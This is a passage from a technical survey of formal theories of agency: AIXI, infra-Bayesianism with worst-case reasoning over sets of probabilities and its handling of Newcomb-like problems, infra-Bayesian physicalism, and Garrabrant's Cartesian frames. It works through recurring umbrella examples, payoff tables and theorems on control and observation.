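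Meulemans and colleagues point out that one can always build a conventional agent that behaves like their optimal planner, by giving it a single environment with the same probabilities as their mixture. They distinguish the two because the conventional agent is certain of its one environment, while theirs is uncertain among many universes. This difference affects behavior when an agent explores by picking a hypothesis at random and acting on it for a while. For the optimal planner, moving from environments to universes changes where its predictions come from but not the form of its decision. Its planning step replaces the probabilities it had for its own actions with any policy it chooses, so it still assumes that nothing can overwrite its choice. Their one-step planner assumes less, since like Self-AIXI it treats only the present action as free. For both planners, actions and percepts still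 alternate, and the modeler still chooses their alphabets.

### AIXI's standing in 2026

In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues treat AIXI as the theoretical limit of machine intelligence, meaning that no agent collects more reward on average over all computable environments when simpler environments count for more. Another agent may still do better in a particular environment. They add that AIXI determines how much to explore without a separate rule, because it explores whenever it expects the information to increase its reward.

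Wyeth and colleagues cite Orseau's 2010 proof that when the class of environments is broad enough, a Bayes-optimal agent can fail to approach the best policy no matter how long it runs. For example, someone who starts out convinced that going out without an umbrella is a disaster never tries it, so she never finds out that she is wrong. This is consistent with AIXI's optimality, because the average that AIXI maximizes uses the same prior weights that may keep it from exploring. Genewein and colleagues note that those weights depend on which universal computer one uses to measure program length, and that this may matter in practice.

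Hutter, Wyeth, Orseau and their co-authors list two problems with AIXI, a theory those three helped build. No program can compute it, and it lies outside its own class of environments, so it cannot represent itself or equally capable agents as parts of the world. They credit Meulemans and colleagues with an extension that addresses the second problem. That judgment is fair as far as representing other agents goes, but the extension does not explain where the alphabets come from or what makes something an action.

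According to the report, universal AI has not been the main driver of modern AI. The report compares the theory to thermodynamics, which does not tell anyone how to build an engine. It adds that training a model to predict large amounts of text can be viewed as a limited approximation of universal prediction. Meulemans and colleagues draw a closer parallel, because present-day models also predict actions and observations in a single stream. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how closely the planning that developers add to such models approximates what AIXI does.

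## What does infra-Bayesianism put in place of a single environment, and when does it drop the boundary?

AIXI's guarantees depend on the true environment being among its hypotheses. Kosoy and Appel built infra-Bayesianism for agents whose hypotheses don't include the true environment, which Kosoy thinks is the case for every realistic agent. She told Daniel Filan in an interview that an agent has to compute with all of its hypotheses, so each must be easier to compute than the agent itself, which rules out an exact description of a world that contains the agent. Reflective oracles avoid the problem, but Kosoy, like Wyeth and colleagues, is uneasy about assuming that the agents share one. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) still call the grain of truth problem open, because they want a general and natural class of strategies that contains its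 own learners.

Infra-Bayesianism uses hypotheses that describe only part of the world. Suppose the world is an endless string of bits in which every even-numbered bit is 0 and the odd-numbered bits follow no rule the agent could compute. A Bayesian's prior, however broad, averages out to a single probability distribution, so it assigns a probability to every bit, including the odd ones. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can instead be the set of all distributions under which the even bits are 0. That hypothesis is true even if no program could produce the odd bits.

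### Sets of probabilities

A credal set is a nonempty, closed, convex set of probability distributions. Convex means that every weighted average of two distributions in the set is also in the set. Closed means that the set includes its edges, so it always has a worst distribution. When there are only two outcomes, a credal set is an interval of probabilities. The term comes from the philosopher Isaac Levi, and economists used such sets long before anyone in AI alignment did.

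Suppose that in version one of the umbrella problem, where she decides without seeing the sky, she knows only that the chance of rain is between 0.1 and 0.4. She has no view on which values in that range are more likely. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty. An infra-Bayesian agent values each option by its lowest expected utility across that range and picks the option with the highest such value.

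| | rain 0.1 | rain 0.25 | rain 0.4 | worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| umbrella | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| none | 9 | 7.5 | 6 | 6 |

She takes the umbrella. A Bayesian who settled on 0.25, the middle of the range, would expect 7.5 from going without it and would leave it at home.

The worst case depends on what is at stake, so the interval can't be replaced by the single probability 0.4. A ticket that pays 10 if it rains is worth 1 to her, because the lowest chance of rain is 0.1. A ticket that pays 10 if it stays dry is worth 6, because the highest chance of rain is 0.4. The two tickets together always pay 10, so under any single probability their values would add up to 10, not 7.

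The lowest probabilities in the set are 0.1 for rain and 0.6 for dry weather, which add up to 0.7. They form a semimeasure with 0.3 missing, where the missing probability is read as ignorance. Credal sets can also express beliefs that semimeasures cannot. If it might snow as well, she could believe that rain and snow are equally likely without knowing how likely either is. The lowest probability of each kind of weather is then 0, so the semimeasure would be the same as if she knew nothing.

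### From sets to hypotheses about interaction

A credal set describes something the agent observes, while a set of environments of the kind AIXI uses can describe something she acts on. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), Appel and Kosoy, writing as Diffractor and Vanessa, use the name Murphy for whatever picks the worst environment from the set.

They then found that a set of environments contains more detail than the theory can use. Suppose the set contains every environment in which the chance of rain is some number from 0.1 to 0.4, whatever she does. Adding an environment in which the chance is 0.1 if she takes the umbrella and 0.4 if she doesn't can't affect any decision, because the possible chances of rain for each option stay the same. They therefore treat sets of environments as less basic than a function that takes a policy and returns a set of probability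 distributions over interaction histories. Later writing calls this function a causal law when it comes from a set of environments. It replaces the single environment used in universal AI, and it can't represent whether her choice influences the weather within the range.

An agent can hold several such hypotheses and give each a prior weight. The value of a policy is then the weighted average of its worst-case values. Suppose she gives equal weight to two hypotheses, one that puts the daily chance of rain between 0.1 and 0.4, and one that puts it no higher than 0.15. Going without the umbrella is worth at worst 6 under the first and 8.5 under the second, an average of 7.25, so she now leaves it at home. A single interval from 0.05 to 0.275, found by averaging the endpoints of the two, gives the same value.

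She learns by shifting weight between these hypotheses. If it rains on a third of days, the second hypothesis loses its weight and she starts carrying the umbrella. If it rains on 12% of days, both hypotheses fit and she can't tell them apart, but she doesn't need to, because going without the umbrella brings her 8.8 a day, more than she could count on under either. She has nothing to learn within the first hypothesis, because the chance of rain may change daily, so a long dry spell is no evidence about tomorrow.

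### What an update has to remember

Diffractor and Vanessa use a small example to show that applying Bayes' rule separately to every distribution in a set causes problems. An agent sees a fair coin land, then says "heads" or "tails". In one environment, Copy, she gets 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the other, Reverse Heads, she gets 0.5 whatever she says if the coin lands tails. If it lands heads, she gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". She has Knightian uncertainty about which environment she is in.

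Before the coin lands, the best policy that doesn't randomize is to say "tails" regardless. It is worth 0.5 in Copy and 0.75 in Reverse Heads, so 0.5 at worst. Naming the true side is worth 1 in Copy but only 0.25 in Reverse Heads. If the coin lands heads and she simply updates both environments, each answer is worth 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so she is indifferent between them, although she clearly preferred "tails" before the coin landed.

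She left out what her policy would have earned if the coin had landed tails, which is an expected 0.5 in Copy and 0.25 in Reverse Heads. If she adds these amounts back, saying "heads" is worth 1 in Copy and 0.25 in Reverse Heads, while saying "tails" is worth 0.5 in Copy and 0.75 in Reverse Heads. The worst cases are 0.25 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails", as they were before the coin landed.

To keep track of this, each member of the set needs two more numbers. An a-measure is a probability distribution μ multiplied by a scale λ, together with an offset b, and it gives a payoff function f the value

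λ · E_μ[f] + b

The scale records the probability this member of the set gave to what she has seen. The offset records what she would have earned in the branches she has ruled out. An infradistribution is a closed, convex set of such objects that meets some further technical conditions, and the value of f is the lowest value any member gives it. After each update, the theory rescales the set so that a constant payoff of 0 is worth 0 and a constant payoff of 1 is worth 1. A credal set is the special case in which every scale is 1 and every offset is 0.

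Kosoy prefers another, equivalent definition. A probability distribution can be treated as a rule that takes a payoff function and returns its expected value. An infradistribution also assigns a value to each payoff function, but under weaker requirements. A payoff that is higher everywhere must not get a lower value, and a mixture of two payoffs must be worth at least the average of their separate values. The two tickets illustrate the second requirement, since holding half of each pays 5 for certain and is worth 5, while the average of their separate values is 3.5.

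After an update, the agent's belief contains part of her utility function, because she can't calculate an offset without knowing how much she valued the outcomes that didn't happen. So two agents with the same hypotheses and evidence can hold different infradistributions if they want different things, which could not happen with Savage's probabilities.

### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick made famous in 1969, an agent can take either box B alone or both box A and box B. Box A always contains $1,000. A predictor that is very good at foreseeing people's choices has already put $1 million in box B if it expected her to take only that box, and nothing if it expected her to take both. Causal decision theory, which counts only what an act brings about, tells her to take both, because her choice can't change what is in box B. People who follow that advice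 usually leave with $1,000, and those who take only box B usually leave with $1 million.

The predictor, like the neighbor who foresees whether the agent will take her umbrella, doesn't fit into any environment in universal AI. Infra-Bayesianism represents the predictor with a set of ordinary environments. One has the prediction "one box" built into it, the other has "both", and the agent has Knightian uncertainty about which she faces. This isn't enough by itself, because the worst case for taking one box is that box B is empty, so she would take both boxes for the sure $1,000.

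Diffractor and Vanessa add what they call the Nirvana trick, which gives the agent an infinite reward if its actions ever contradict the built-in prediction.

| | prediction: one box | prediction: both | worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| takes one box | $1,000,000 | infinite | $1,000,000 |
| takes both | infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent takes one box. A wrong prediction would bring infinite reward, so it can never be the worst case, and she plans as if the prediction will be right. This assumption never conflicts with anything she observes, because the predictor is never wrong and she never receives the infinite reward. The original version requires policies that don't randomize, because even a tiny chance of an infinite reward has infinite expected value. An agent who wants to flip a coin has to treat it as part of the environment, where the coin may be biased or the predictor may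 be able to read it.

Kosoy told Filan that she introduced infinite reward as a hack. She and Appel later noticed that they could get the same effect by allowing empty sets. If nothing can happen after some action under a hypothesis, the worst case is a minimum over an empty set, which is infinite by convention, so infinite reward represents something that can't happen.

*Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism*, a post in Brittany Gelb's introductory sequence *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, extends this by allowing distributions that add up to less than 1. The missing part is the probability of a contradiction, a third interpretation alongside death and ignorance. The post measures losses instead of rewards, with 0 as the best result, so a contradiction adds nothing to the expected loss.

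In counterfactual mugging, for example, a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on heads. Her loss is scaled so that gaining $10,000 is 0, losing $100 is 1 and no change is 0.99. If her policy is to pay, the hypothesis that predicts this gives an expected loss of 0.5. The hypothesis that predicts she will refuse is contradicted on heads, so only tails counts, for a loss of 0.495, and the worst case is 0.5. If her policy is to refuse, the worst case is the correct prediction, with a loss of 0.99. She should therefore pay, even after she has seen the coin land heads.

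A commenter on the explanatory post *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* objected that the treatment of Newcomb's problem looks the same as evidential decision theory with zero belief in wrong predictions. This is fair for Newcomb's problem, where both rules take one box, but they differ in a problem called XOR blackmail. A house has a 1% chance of a termite infestation that would cost the owner $1 million. A blackmailer who knows whether the house is infested and can predict the owner sends her a letter asking for $1,000, but only if either the house is infested or she will pay, not both. Once she has the letter, paying is good evidence that the house is sound, so evidential decision theory tells her to pay. An owner who would pay gets the letter whenever the house is sound, which is 99% of the time, so her expected loss is $10,990. An owner who would refuse has an expected loss of $10,000,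 and the infra-Bayesian agent refuses.

The infra-Bayesian agent refuses largely because she compares whole policies before any letter arrives, and an evidential reasoner who did the same would also refuse. The offsets let the infra-Bayesian agent update on the letter and still act on the policy she would have chosen beforehand. The sets let her describe a predictor using only environments that respond to past actions.

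The method fails in one version of Newcomb's problem. Both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills box B only if it expects the agent to take just that box when she sees it full. An agent who would do so should get $1 million. But one hypothesis is that the predictor expects her to take both boxes whatever she sees. Box B is then empty, she takes both boxes as predicted, and she leaves with $1,000. She never sees a full box, so nothing contradicts the prediction about what she would do with one. Her worst case is therefore at most $1,000, whatever she would have done with a full box.

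This problem violates a condition that Kosoy and Appel call pseudocausality, which roughly requires that what happens never depends on what the agent would do in a situation that has probability zero. The post in Gelb's sequence states a theorem that when pseudocausality holds, the best policy in the infra-Bayesian model is also best in the original problem, in the limit of an agent who faces the problem repeatedly and cares about the distant future. A little noise restores pseudocausality. Suppose the predictor fills box B by mistake 1% of the time. An agent who takes only box B whenever it is full will eventually contradict the hypothesis that she takes both boxes. That hypothesis has about a 5% chance of surviving 300 rounds, so over many rounds it stops being the worst case.

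### How much an agent can learn and compute

Researchers use regret to measure whether an agent who always expects the worst can learn. In the repeated problems that Kosoy and Pathak study, which they call robust bandits, the learner doesn't know the true hypothesis. Each round she picks an option, and an adversary picks any distribution that the true hypothesis allows for that option. She then sees the outcome and collects a reward. Her regret is the best worst-case value under the true hypothesis minus what she earned, added up over all the rounds. If the chance of rain is between 0.1 and 0.4, that value is 7 a day, so always carrying the umbrella has zero regret even if it never rains.

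Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, worked out when an agent can achieve low regret for hypotheses of this kind. Their upper and lower bounds don't match, but they are close enough to determine in which problems regret can grow at most as fast as the number of rounds raised to some fixed power below one. Appel and Kosoy left open how much computation the learner needs.

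Kosoy and Pathak address that question in the special case where options and outcomes are points in space and the average outcome depends linearly on the option. A hypothesis fixes some features of the average outcome and leaves the rest to the adversary. For instance, it might fix how the average rainfall depends on the route she takes and leave the wind to the adversary. They found an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially and whose regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds, the best possible rate. Loosely, it keeps a growing region of the combinations of option and outcome that it has evidence for, and picks the option whose worst outcome in that region is best. It may never learn the whole hypothesis, because it doesn't need to know about any freedom the adversary never uses.

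They also prove that several small generalizations make the problem NP-hard, which means that no efficient algorithm exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. They describe the work as a small step, and that seems right, because the agent's actions in these problems don't affect later rounds, whereas the theory was meant for agents whose actions have lasting effects.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) describe what they say is the first infra-Bayesian agent run on a computer in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. Their program stores only the corners of each infradistribution, since the other members never affect the minimum. When an infradistribution has a single member, the agent behaves exactly like a Bayesian agent.

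One of their tests resembles the umbrella problem. The first of two slot machines pays out with a probability from 0.3 to 0.7 and the second with a probability from 0.4 to 0.8, and these probabilities can change every round. The agent always plays the second machine because its lowest probability is higher, and would keep doing so even if the first machine kept paying more. The paper compares it with Bayesian agents who are certain that each machine's probability is at a particular end of its range. This is a weak comparison because, as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, a Bayesian who spread her belief evenly over the ranges would also play the second machine.

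In a second test the agent does learn. One machine pays out with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and in risky worlds the better one sometimes loses the agent 1,000. The agent assigns probabilities to which machine is better but none to whether the world is risky. When 99% of worlds were risky, its median regret was 9.6, the same as that of a Bayesian who knew this, while a Bayesian who thought only 1% were risky had a median regret of about 610. When 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, against 0.4 for a Bayesian who knew the odds.

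Their program also handles Newcomb's problem with an imperfect predictor, but the modeler gives the agent the predictor's accuracy and the full table of payoffs, so the agent has nothing to learn. The program covers only problems with no lasting state, finitely many outcomes and few hypotheses.

### Computations in place of histories

The theory described so far keeps universal AI's boundary between an alphabet of actions and an alphabet of percepts. It can represent a predictor, but only as something an ordinary environment might contain, and it still doesn't represent the agent as part of the world.

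In Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, each hypothesis instead jointly describes the outputs of computations and the state of the physical world. Physical states can be particles in one hypothesis and fields in another. The agent cares about which computations the universe runs, so it can change its mind about physics without changing the kind of thing it cares about. The agent is a program rather than a policy that acts on the world from outside, and the universe may run that program once, in several places or nowhere.

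This requires a way to tell whether a universe runs a given program. Kosoy and Appel use a mathematical operation called the bridge transform. It extends a hypothesis about outputs and physical states to include which facts about computations are physically manifest, meaning, roughly, which programs the universe runs.

Suppose a program outputs the millionth binary digit of π, and a screen shows 0. On one hypothesis, a computer behind the screen works out the digit and displays it, so the digit and the screen must be both 0 or both 1. On another hypothesis, somebody painted a 0 on the screen, so it shows 0 whatever the digit is. If the digit were changed and the screen left as it is, the result would be impossible under the first hypothesis. The state of the screen therefore depends on the digit, and the program counts as running. Under the second hypothesis the result is possible, so nothing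 in the physical world need reflect the digit, and the program doesn't have to be running.

The test for whether the universe is running a program works only if the agent has Knightian uncertainty about the digit. If she were certain that it was 0, changing it would give a forbidden result on both hypotheses, and the program would count as running even behind the painted screen. Giving each digit a probability of exactly one half doesn't help, because changing every 1 to a 0 produces a distribution that she has ruled out. With ordinary probabilities, more or less every program would count as running all the time. Unlike Savage's theory, this one allows such uncertainty about mathematics.

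The agent must also have Knightian uncertainty about the output of its own program in order to ask what would happen if it took the umbrella. It then compares the possible outputs. If, under some hypothesis, the universe runs the program and gets a different output from the one being considered, that is a contradiction, which the worst-case calculation leaves out, as it does in Newcomb's problem.

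This handles several cases that trouble AIXI. A neighbor who predicts her perfectly may be running her program himself, in which case his prediction and her choice are the same output in two places. The drug that makes her leave the umbrella behind is a physical event after which the universe no longer runs her program in that body. An exact copy of her in a prisoner's dilemma is the same program, so it can't choose differently. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a later post that reworks the theory, describes the underlying view that something exists if the universe runs the corresponding computation anywhere, in any way. An agent that reasons like this has no grounds for treating itself as special.

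The hypotheses therefore no longer assume a boundary between agent and environment, and the agent can look for itself in the world. The modeler still has to supply the program, including the format of its inputs and outputs, which is where the two alphabets are now specified. The theory provides a way to find where a given program is running, but it gives no criterion for which of the many programs a universe runs are agents.

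### The monotonicity problem

The bridge transform can show that a universe must be running a program, but never that it isn't. In the painted screen example, the hypothesis leaves open whether the program is running. Under the worst-case rule, an agent that wants the program to run assumes that it doesn't unless the universe must be running it, so the agent has a reason to build a computer that runs it. An agent that wants the program not to run assumes that it runs whatever action the agent takes, so this preference never affects its decisions.

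The original theory therefore requires preferences to be monotonic, meaning that running more computations, with everything else the same, can never make the universe worse. Human preferences don't look monotonic, since most people would rather that nobody be tortured. If a person's experiences are computations, this is a preference that certain computations not run. An agent with monotonic preferences could not consider a life of unbroken agony worse than no life at all.

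In a review she wrote about a year after the original post, Kosoy called this the strongest objection to *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*. She wrote that every solution she knew of "requires biting a strange philosophical bullet". She had spent most of that year on regret bounds for the earlier version of the theory and had made little progress on the open problems of this one, but she had found no new faults in it. It was still her best guess at how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent, and she saw it as a clue to her conjecture that capable minds tend toward a common type.

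*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* calls the monotonicity requirement the biggest limitation of the earlier formulation and offers new definitions that remove it. If those definitions hold up, the theory can represent an agent who wants some computations not to happen. The regret bounds, the efficient algorithm and the working program of 2025 and 2026 are all for the version that keeps the boundary.

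## What is an agent when the theory starts from a choice between options?

Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames start with fewer assumptions than universal AI or infra-Bayesianism. Garrabrant keeps only the idea that an agent chooses among options, and leaves out actions, percepts, time, probability and reward. He then tries to recover some of these from the pattern of results in a table.

In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020), Garrabrant proposes a theory of agency that derives control, observation, subagents and time from the table. He takes this approach from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who starts from the joint probabilities of many variables and derives a diagram of causes.

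### A table of worlds

A Cartesian frame consists of a set A of agent options, a set E of environment options, and a function that assigns a world to each pair. If the agent takes option a and the environment takes option e, the resulting world is a · e. A frame with finitely many options can be written as a table with a row for each agent option and a column for each environment option.

Garrabrant's own running example is an umbrella problem without the utilities. When she can't see the sky, the frame is:

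| | rain | dry |
|---|---|---|
| umbrella | umbrella, rain | umbrella, dry |
| none | none, rain | none, dry |

When she sees the sky before choosing, it has four rows:

| | rain | dry |
|---|---|---|
| always take it | umbrella, rain | umbrella, dry |
| never take it | none, rain | none, dry |
| take it if it rains | umbrella, rain | none, dry |
| take it if it is dry | none, rain | umbrella, dry |

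Mathematicians already called this object a Chu space and had studied it mostly in category theory, which describes mathematical structures through the maps between them. Garrabrant renamed it because he had a particular interpretation in mind. He describes the rows as ways the agent can choose to be, rather than as actions, so a single row can be a policy that covers a whole year.

The table also resembles what game theorists call the normal form of a game, with worlds in the cells instead of payoffs. Suppose one player offers another either 6 or 3 out of 12 dollars, and the second player accepts or rejects the offer. The second player has four strategies, such as accepting 6 and rejecting 3, so her table has four rows and two columns, like the one for the umbrella owner who sees the sky. Garrabrant asks how much one could work out about the original game, including who moved first and who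 knew what, from such a table without its labels.

Without labels, "always take the umbrella" is no simpler an option than "take it if it rains." The agent's basic options could equally be to match the weather or to mismatch it, with always taking the umbrella as a policy built from those two. Garrabrant deliberately favors neither description.

### What an agent can control

An agent can ensure an event if some row lies entirely inside it, and prevent an event if some row lies entirely outside it. If she can do both, she controls it.

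The umbrella owner who can't see the sky controls whether she has the umbrella, because she has it throughout one row and never in the other. Of the sixteen events, she can ensure seven but controls only two, having the umbrella and not having it. If she sees the sky, she can ensure nine events and controls four, now including a match between umbrella and weather and a mismatch. Jeffrey's theory needed extra propositions to distinguish a policy of matching from a lucky match. Here a match is the same set of worlds in both tables, but she controls it only when she sees the sky.

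If an agent can ensure an event, she can also ensure everything that follows from it. She therefore controls far more than what an output channel would carry, and a modeler doesn't have to decide whether a speaker's output is the movement of her mouth or the words she says.

Garrabrant adds a third column in which a meteor hits the earth before the agent is born. Every row has the same world in that column, so every event she can ensure includes that world, and she can't prevent any event that includes it. By the definition, she controls nothing. She can still ensure that if no meteor strikes, she has the umbrella. If she assumes no meteor will come, which amounts to deleting the column, she regains control. Universal AI represents the agent's death as missing probability, whereas a frame represents her never existing as a world that none of her options can change.

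### What an agent can observe

A frame has no percepts, so Garrabrant defines observation through choice. An agent can observe an event S if, for any two of her options a and b, she has a third option c with the following property in every column e:

- if c · e is in S, then c · e = a · e
- if c · e is not in S, then c · e = b · e

In other words, the agent can act as in a if S holds and as in b if it doesn't. To observe rain, the umbrella owner needs an option that combines "umbrella" in rain with "none" in dry weather. The two-row table has no such row, but the four-row table has one for every combination. So she observes rain only in the four-row table, where she sees the sky, although in both tables she controls whether she has the umbrella.

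Rohin Shah points out in his *Alignment Newsletter* that this criterion fails if even one combination is missing. Suppose she can see the sky but could never bring herself to carry an umbrella in the sun and leave it at home in the rain. If we delete that row, she no longer observes rain, because no remaining row combines "never take it" in rain with "always take it" in dry weather. So observing, as Garrabrant defines it, is closer to a power than to a kind of perception.

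### No agent observes what it controls

The first theorem in Garrabrant's theory is that if a frame has at least one column, no event in it is both controllable and observable. Suppose the umbrella owner both controls and observes whether she has the umbrella. Then she must have an option that gives the same world as "none" if she has the umbrella, and the same world as "umbrella" if she doesn't. If this option leaves her with the umbrella, it must give the same world as "none", in which she has no umbrella. If it leaves her without one, it must give the same world as "umbrella", in which she has one. Both cases are contradictions. The same argument works for any event, because controlling it requires a row inside the event and a row outside it, and observing it then requires an option that matches the outside row if the event happens and the inside row if it doesn't.

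The proof needs only one column that contains worlds both inside and outside the event. So if an agent observes an event, each column must lie wholly inside or wholly outside it, which means the environment alone determines whether the event happens. This condition isn't sufficient for observation, because the environment alone also determines the weather when the owner can't see the sky.

At one extreme, a bystander with one option and four columns, one for each world, controls nothing and observes all sixteen events. This holds even if her eyes are shut, because any combination of her options is just that one option. At the other extreme, an agent with four options and a single column, who decides both the weather and the umbrella, controls every event except the empty one and the one that contains all four worlds, and observes only those two. Garrabrant accepts both strange results, because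 in a theory about choices, the nearest thing to an input is whatever an agent can make her choices depend on.

He also thinks the theorem suggests a notion of time, since what an agent observes must in some sense come before what she controls. Universal AI assumes such an order when it requires that percepts not depend on later actions.

This order can differ from the order of events in time. For example, Universal AI couldn't include the neighbor who always announces correctly whether she will take her umbrella, but a frame can. In the "umbrella" row he has announced "umbrella", and in the "none" row he has announced "none". She therefore controls the announcement, even though he makes it first, and by the theorem she can't observe it. This makes sense, because if she could hear it and respond however she liked, she could do the opposite and make his announcement false.

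But a modeler could also write the announcement into the columns, and the table would then include worlds in which the neighbor is mistaken. Garrabrant and colleagues set up Newcomb's problem this way, with one column for a full box and one for an empty box. The theory does not determine which table is right.

### Comparing frames

To compare two frames over the same worlds, the theory uses a pair of functions called a morphism. A morphism from C = (A, E, ·) to D = (B, F, ⋆) consists of a function g from A to B and a function h from F to E such that, for every a in A and f in F,

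a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f

We can think of a morphism from C to D as an adapter that lets C's agent play against D's environment. Suppose the agent picks a, a row of C's table, while the environment picks f, a column of D's table. To find the resulting world, we can translate her option into a row of D, g(a), and look up the result in D's table, or translate the environment's option into a column of C, h(f), and look up the result in C's table. The equation requires both to give the same world. The agent's options are mapped from C to D because she is entering D's game, and the environment's options are mapped from D to C because she has to face D's environment through the columns of her own table.

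There is a morphism from the frame where the umbrella owner can't see the sky to the one where she can. It sends "umbrella" to "always take it" and "none" to "never take it", and leaves the weather unchanged. There is no morphism in the other direction, because it would have to send "take it if it rains" to "umbrella" or "none", and each of those rows contains a world that "take it if it rains" never produces.

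A morphism from C to D therefore suggests that D's agent is at least as strong as C's. Shah warns that this reading has many caveats. For example, there is a morphism from the two-row frame to the same frame with the dry column deleted, even though the agent there has no new options and only faces fewer possibilities.

Suppose the owner can carry the umbrella in her left hand or her right, and the worlds don't record which. The table then has two identical rows. The theory treats two frames as the same, and calls them biextensionally equivalent, if deleting duplicate rows and columns leaves tables that differ only in their labels. Two options with the same result in every environment therefore count as one. If the worlds don't record what the agent was thinking, two lines of thought that lead to the same behavior are also the same option.

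### Finer and coarser worlds

A modeler can describe the same situation in more or less detail. She gets a coarser frame by applying a function from the detailed worlds to less detailed ones in every cell. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of someone who may ask for chocolate or not, in four environments. The available snacks are only oranges, only apples, oranges and chocolate, or apples and chocolate. If the worlds record only how much the person enjoys her snack, which is 3 for chocolate and 2 for any fruit, the columns that differ only in the type of fruit become duplicates, and the four columns reduce to two.

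Coarsening can also change what an agent observes, as Garrabrant shows in *Functors and Coarse Worlds* (2020). In his example, someone gives an AI a number and asks whether it is prime. The AI can work out the answer, which makes it run hot, or answer without thinking and stay cool. It can also waste energy.

| | number is prime | number is not prime |
|---|---|---|
| work it out, answer correctly | right, hot | right, hot |
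| work it out, answer incorrectly | wrong, hot | wrong, hot |
| say "prime" without thinking | right, cool | wrong, cool |
| say "not prime" without thinking | wrong, cool | right, cool |
| waste energy, say "prime" | right, hot | wrong, hot |
| waste energy, say "not prime" | wrong, hot | right, hot |

The worlds also record whether the number was prime. If they leave out the heat, the last two rows duplicate the two above them. The remaining four rows contain every combination, so the AI observes whether the number is prime. It doesn't when the heat is included, because combining "say 'prime' without thinking" for primes with "say 'not prime' without thinking" for other numbers would require an option that is right in both columns and stays cool, and there is none.

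Garrabrant proves that if the coarse worlds can still express an event, an agent that observes it at the fine level also observes it at the coarse level, but the reverse isn't always true. However, an agent controls such an event at one level exactly when it controls it at the other.

The umbrella owner has the same difficulty as the AI. She has to look up to see the sky. If the worlds record whether she looked, no option gives her the result of one plan without looking when it rains and the result of a different plan without looking when it doesn't. So whether she observes rain depends on whether the modeler leaves the glance out of the worlds.

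### Agents inside agents

Frames can also describe an agent that is part of another agent, which universal AI has no direct way to represent. Roughly, C's agent is a subagent of D's agent if C's agent is playing a game whose result is the option D's agent takes. For example, a football player is a subagent of her team. Her choice and her teammates' choices together determine what the team does, which combines with the other team's choices to determine how the match goes. Her environment includes both the other team and her own teammates.

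A person who makes a commitment becomes a subagent of her earlier self in this sense. Suppose the umbrella owner sees the sky but promises to decide without regard to it. The promise deletes "take it if it rains" and "take it if it is dry" from the four-row table, leaving the two-row table. Garrabrant and colleagues call her an additive subagent because adding options is enough to recover the original agent.

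They call a member of a team a multiplicative subagent, because the team's options are combinations of the members' options. Suppose two people share the umbrella owner's four-row table, and one decides what to do if it rains while the other, her partner, decides what to do if it is dry. The one in charge of rain has this frame, once we delete a duplicate column:

| | rain | dry, partner takes it | dry, partner leaves it |
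|---|---|---|---|
| take it | umbrella, rain | umbrella, dry | none, dry |
| leave it | none, rain | umbrella, dry | none, dry |

Garrabrant proves that an agent observes whether it is raining exactly when one can split the agent into a team of two, one whose choice matters only in rain and one whose choice matters only in dry weather.

The four-row table can also be built from two frames, one where it always rains and one where it never does. Garrabrant combines them by giving the agent a choice in each and letting the environment pick which one applies. He connects this construction with agents who update on what they see, because each starting frame leaves out the other kind of weather. In the team construction, each member's table still includes the worlds where her choice makes no difference, and he connects that construction with agents who don't update, such as the one who would pay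 in counterfactual mugging.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every subagent can be obtained by deleting some of an agent's options and then splitting the remaining choice among the members of a team. A subagent needn't be weaker than the whole. In one of Garrabrant's examples, Alice can choose cake, choose pie, or leave the decision to Bob. Alice is a subagent of the team she forms with Bob, whose options are cake and pie. If she commits never to leave the decision to Bob, her options also become cake and pie, so the team is also a subagent of Alice.

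Splitting an agent can lose information. In Shah's example, Alice and Bob can each press a button, and the worlds record only whether anyone pressed it. As a team they fully control the button. Alice's frame has an environment that might press it, but the frame doesn't show that Bob is the only other person who could. If the worlds recorded who pressed the button, one could reconstruct the team's frame from the separate frames.

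Subagents also let the theory describe time, which a single frame leaves out. When Alice plays white against Bob in a game of chess, the rows of a frame can be her strategies for the whole game. Bob's first move isn't observable in this frame, because her first move can't depend on it. But if we treat her first move as part of the environment, we get a subagent that makes all her later moves and does observe Bob's first move. Repeating this after each move gives a series of frames in which she controls less and observes more as the game goes on.

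### A boundary the modeler draws

Many frames fit the four umbrella worlds. The agent may be the owner with or without a view of the sky, the bystander with no options, or the owner and the weather together. We can also swap the rows and columns, so that the weather becomes the agent, controlling whether it rains, and the owner becomes its environment. Each frame puts the boundary between agent and environment in a different place, and the theory doesn't rank them.

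Shah shows how little it takes to count as an agent by treating the atmosphere as one. It "chooses" whether to trap sunlight, while the ice sheets either melt or don't. He says the example is deliberately unnatural and tells readers not to expect a result that would help anyone find the agents in a neural network. Garrabrant's tools can be used to relate one boundary to another after a modeler has drawn both.

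The modeler supplies the agent's freedom to choose, the set of worlds and their level of detail, and the function that gives the world for each pair of options, one for the agent and one for the environment. The theory derives control, observation, subagents and a kind of time from these. It includes no beliefs, goals or probabilities. It can't express that an aching knee makes a woman more likely to take her umbrella, because a frame contains the options she could choose but not which ones she tends to choose.

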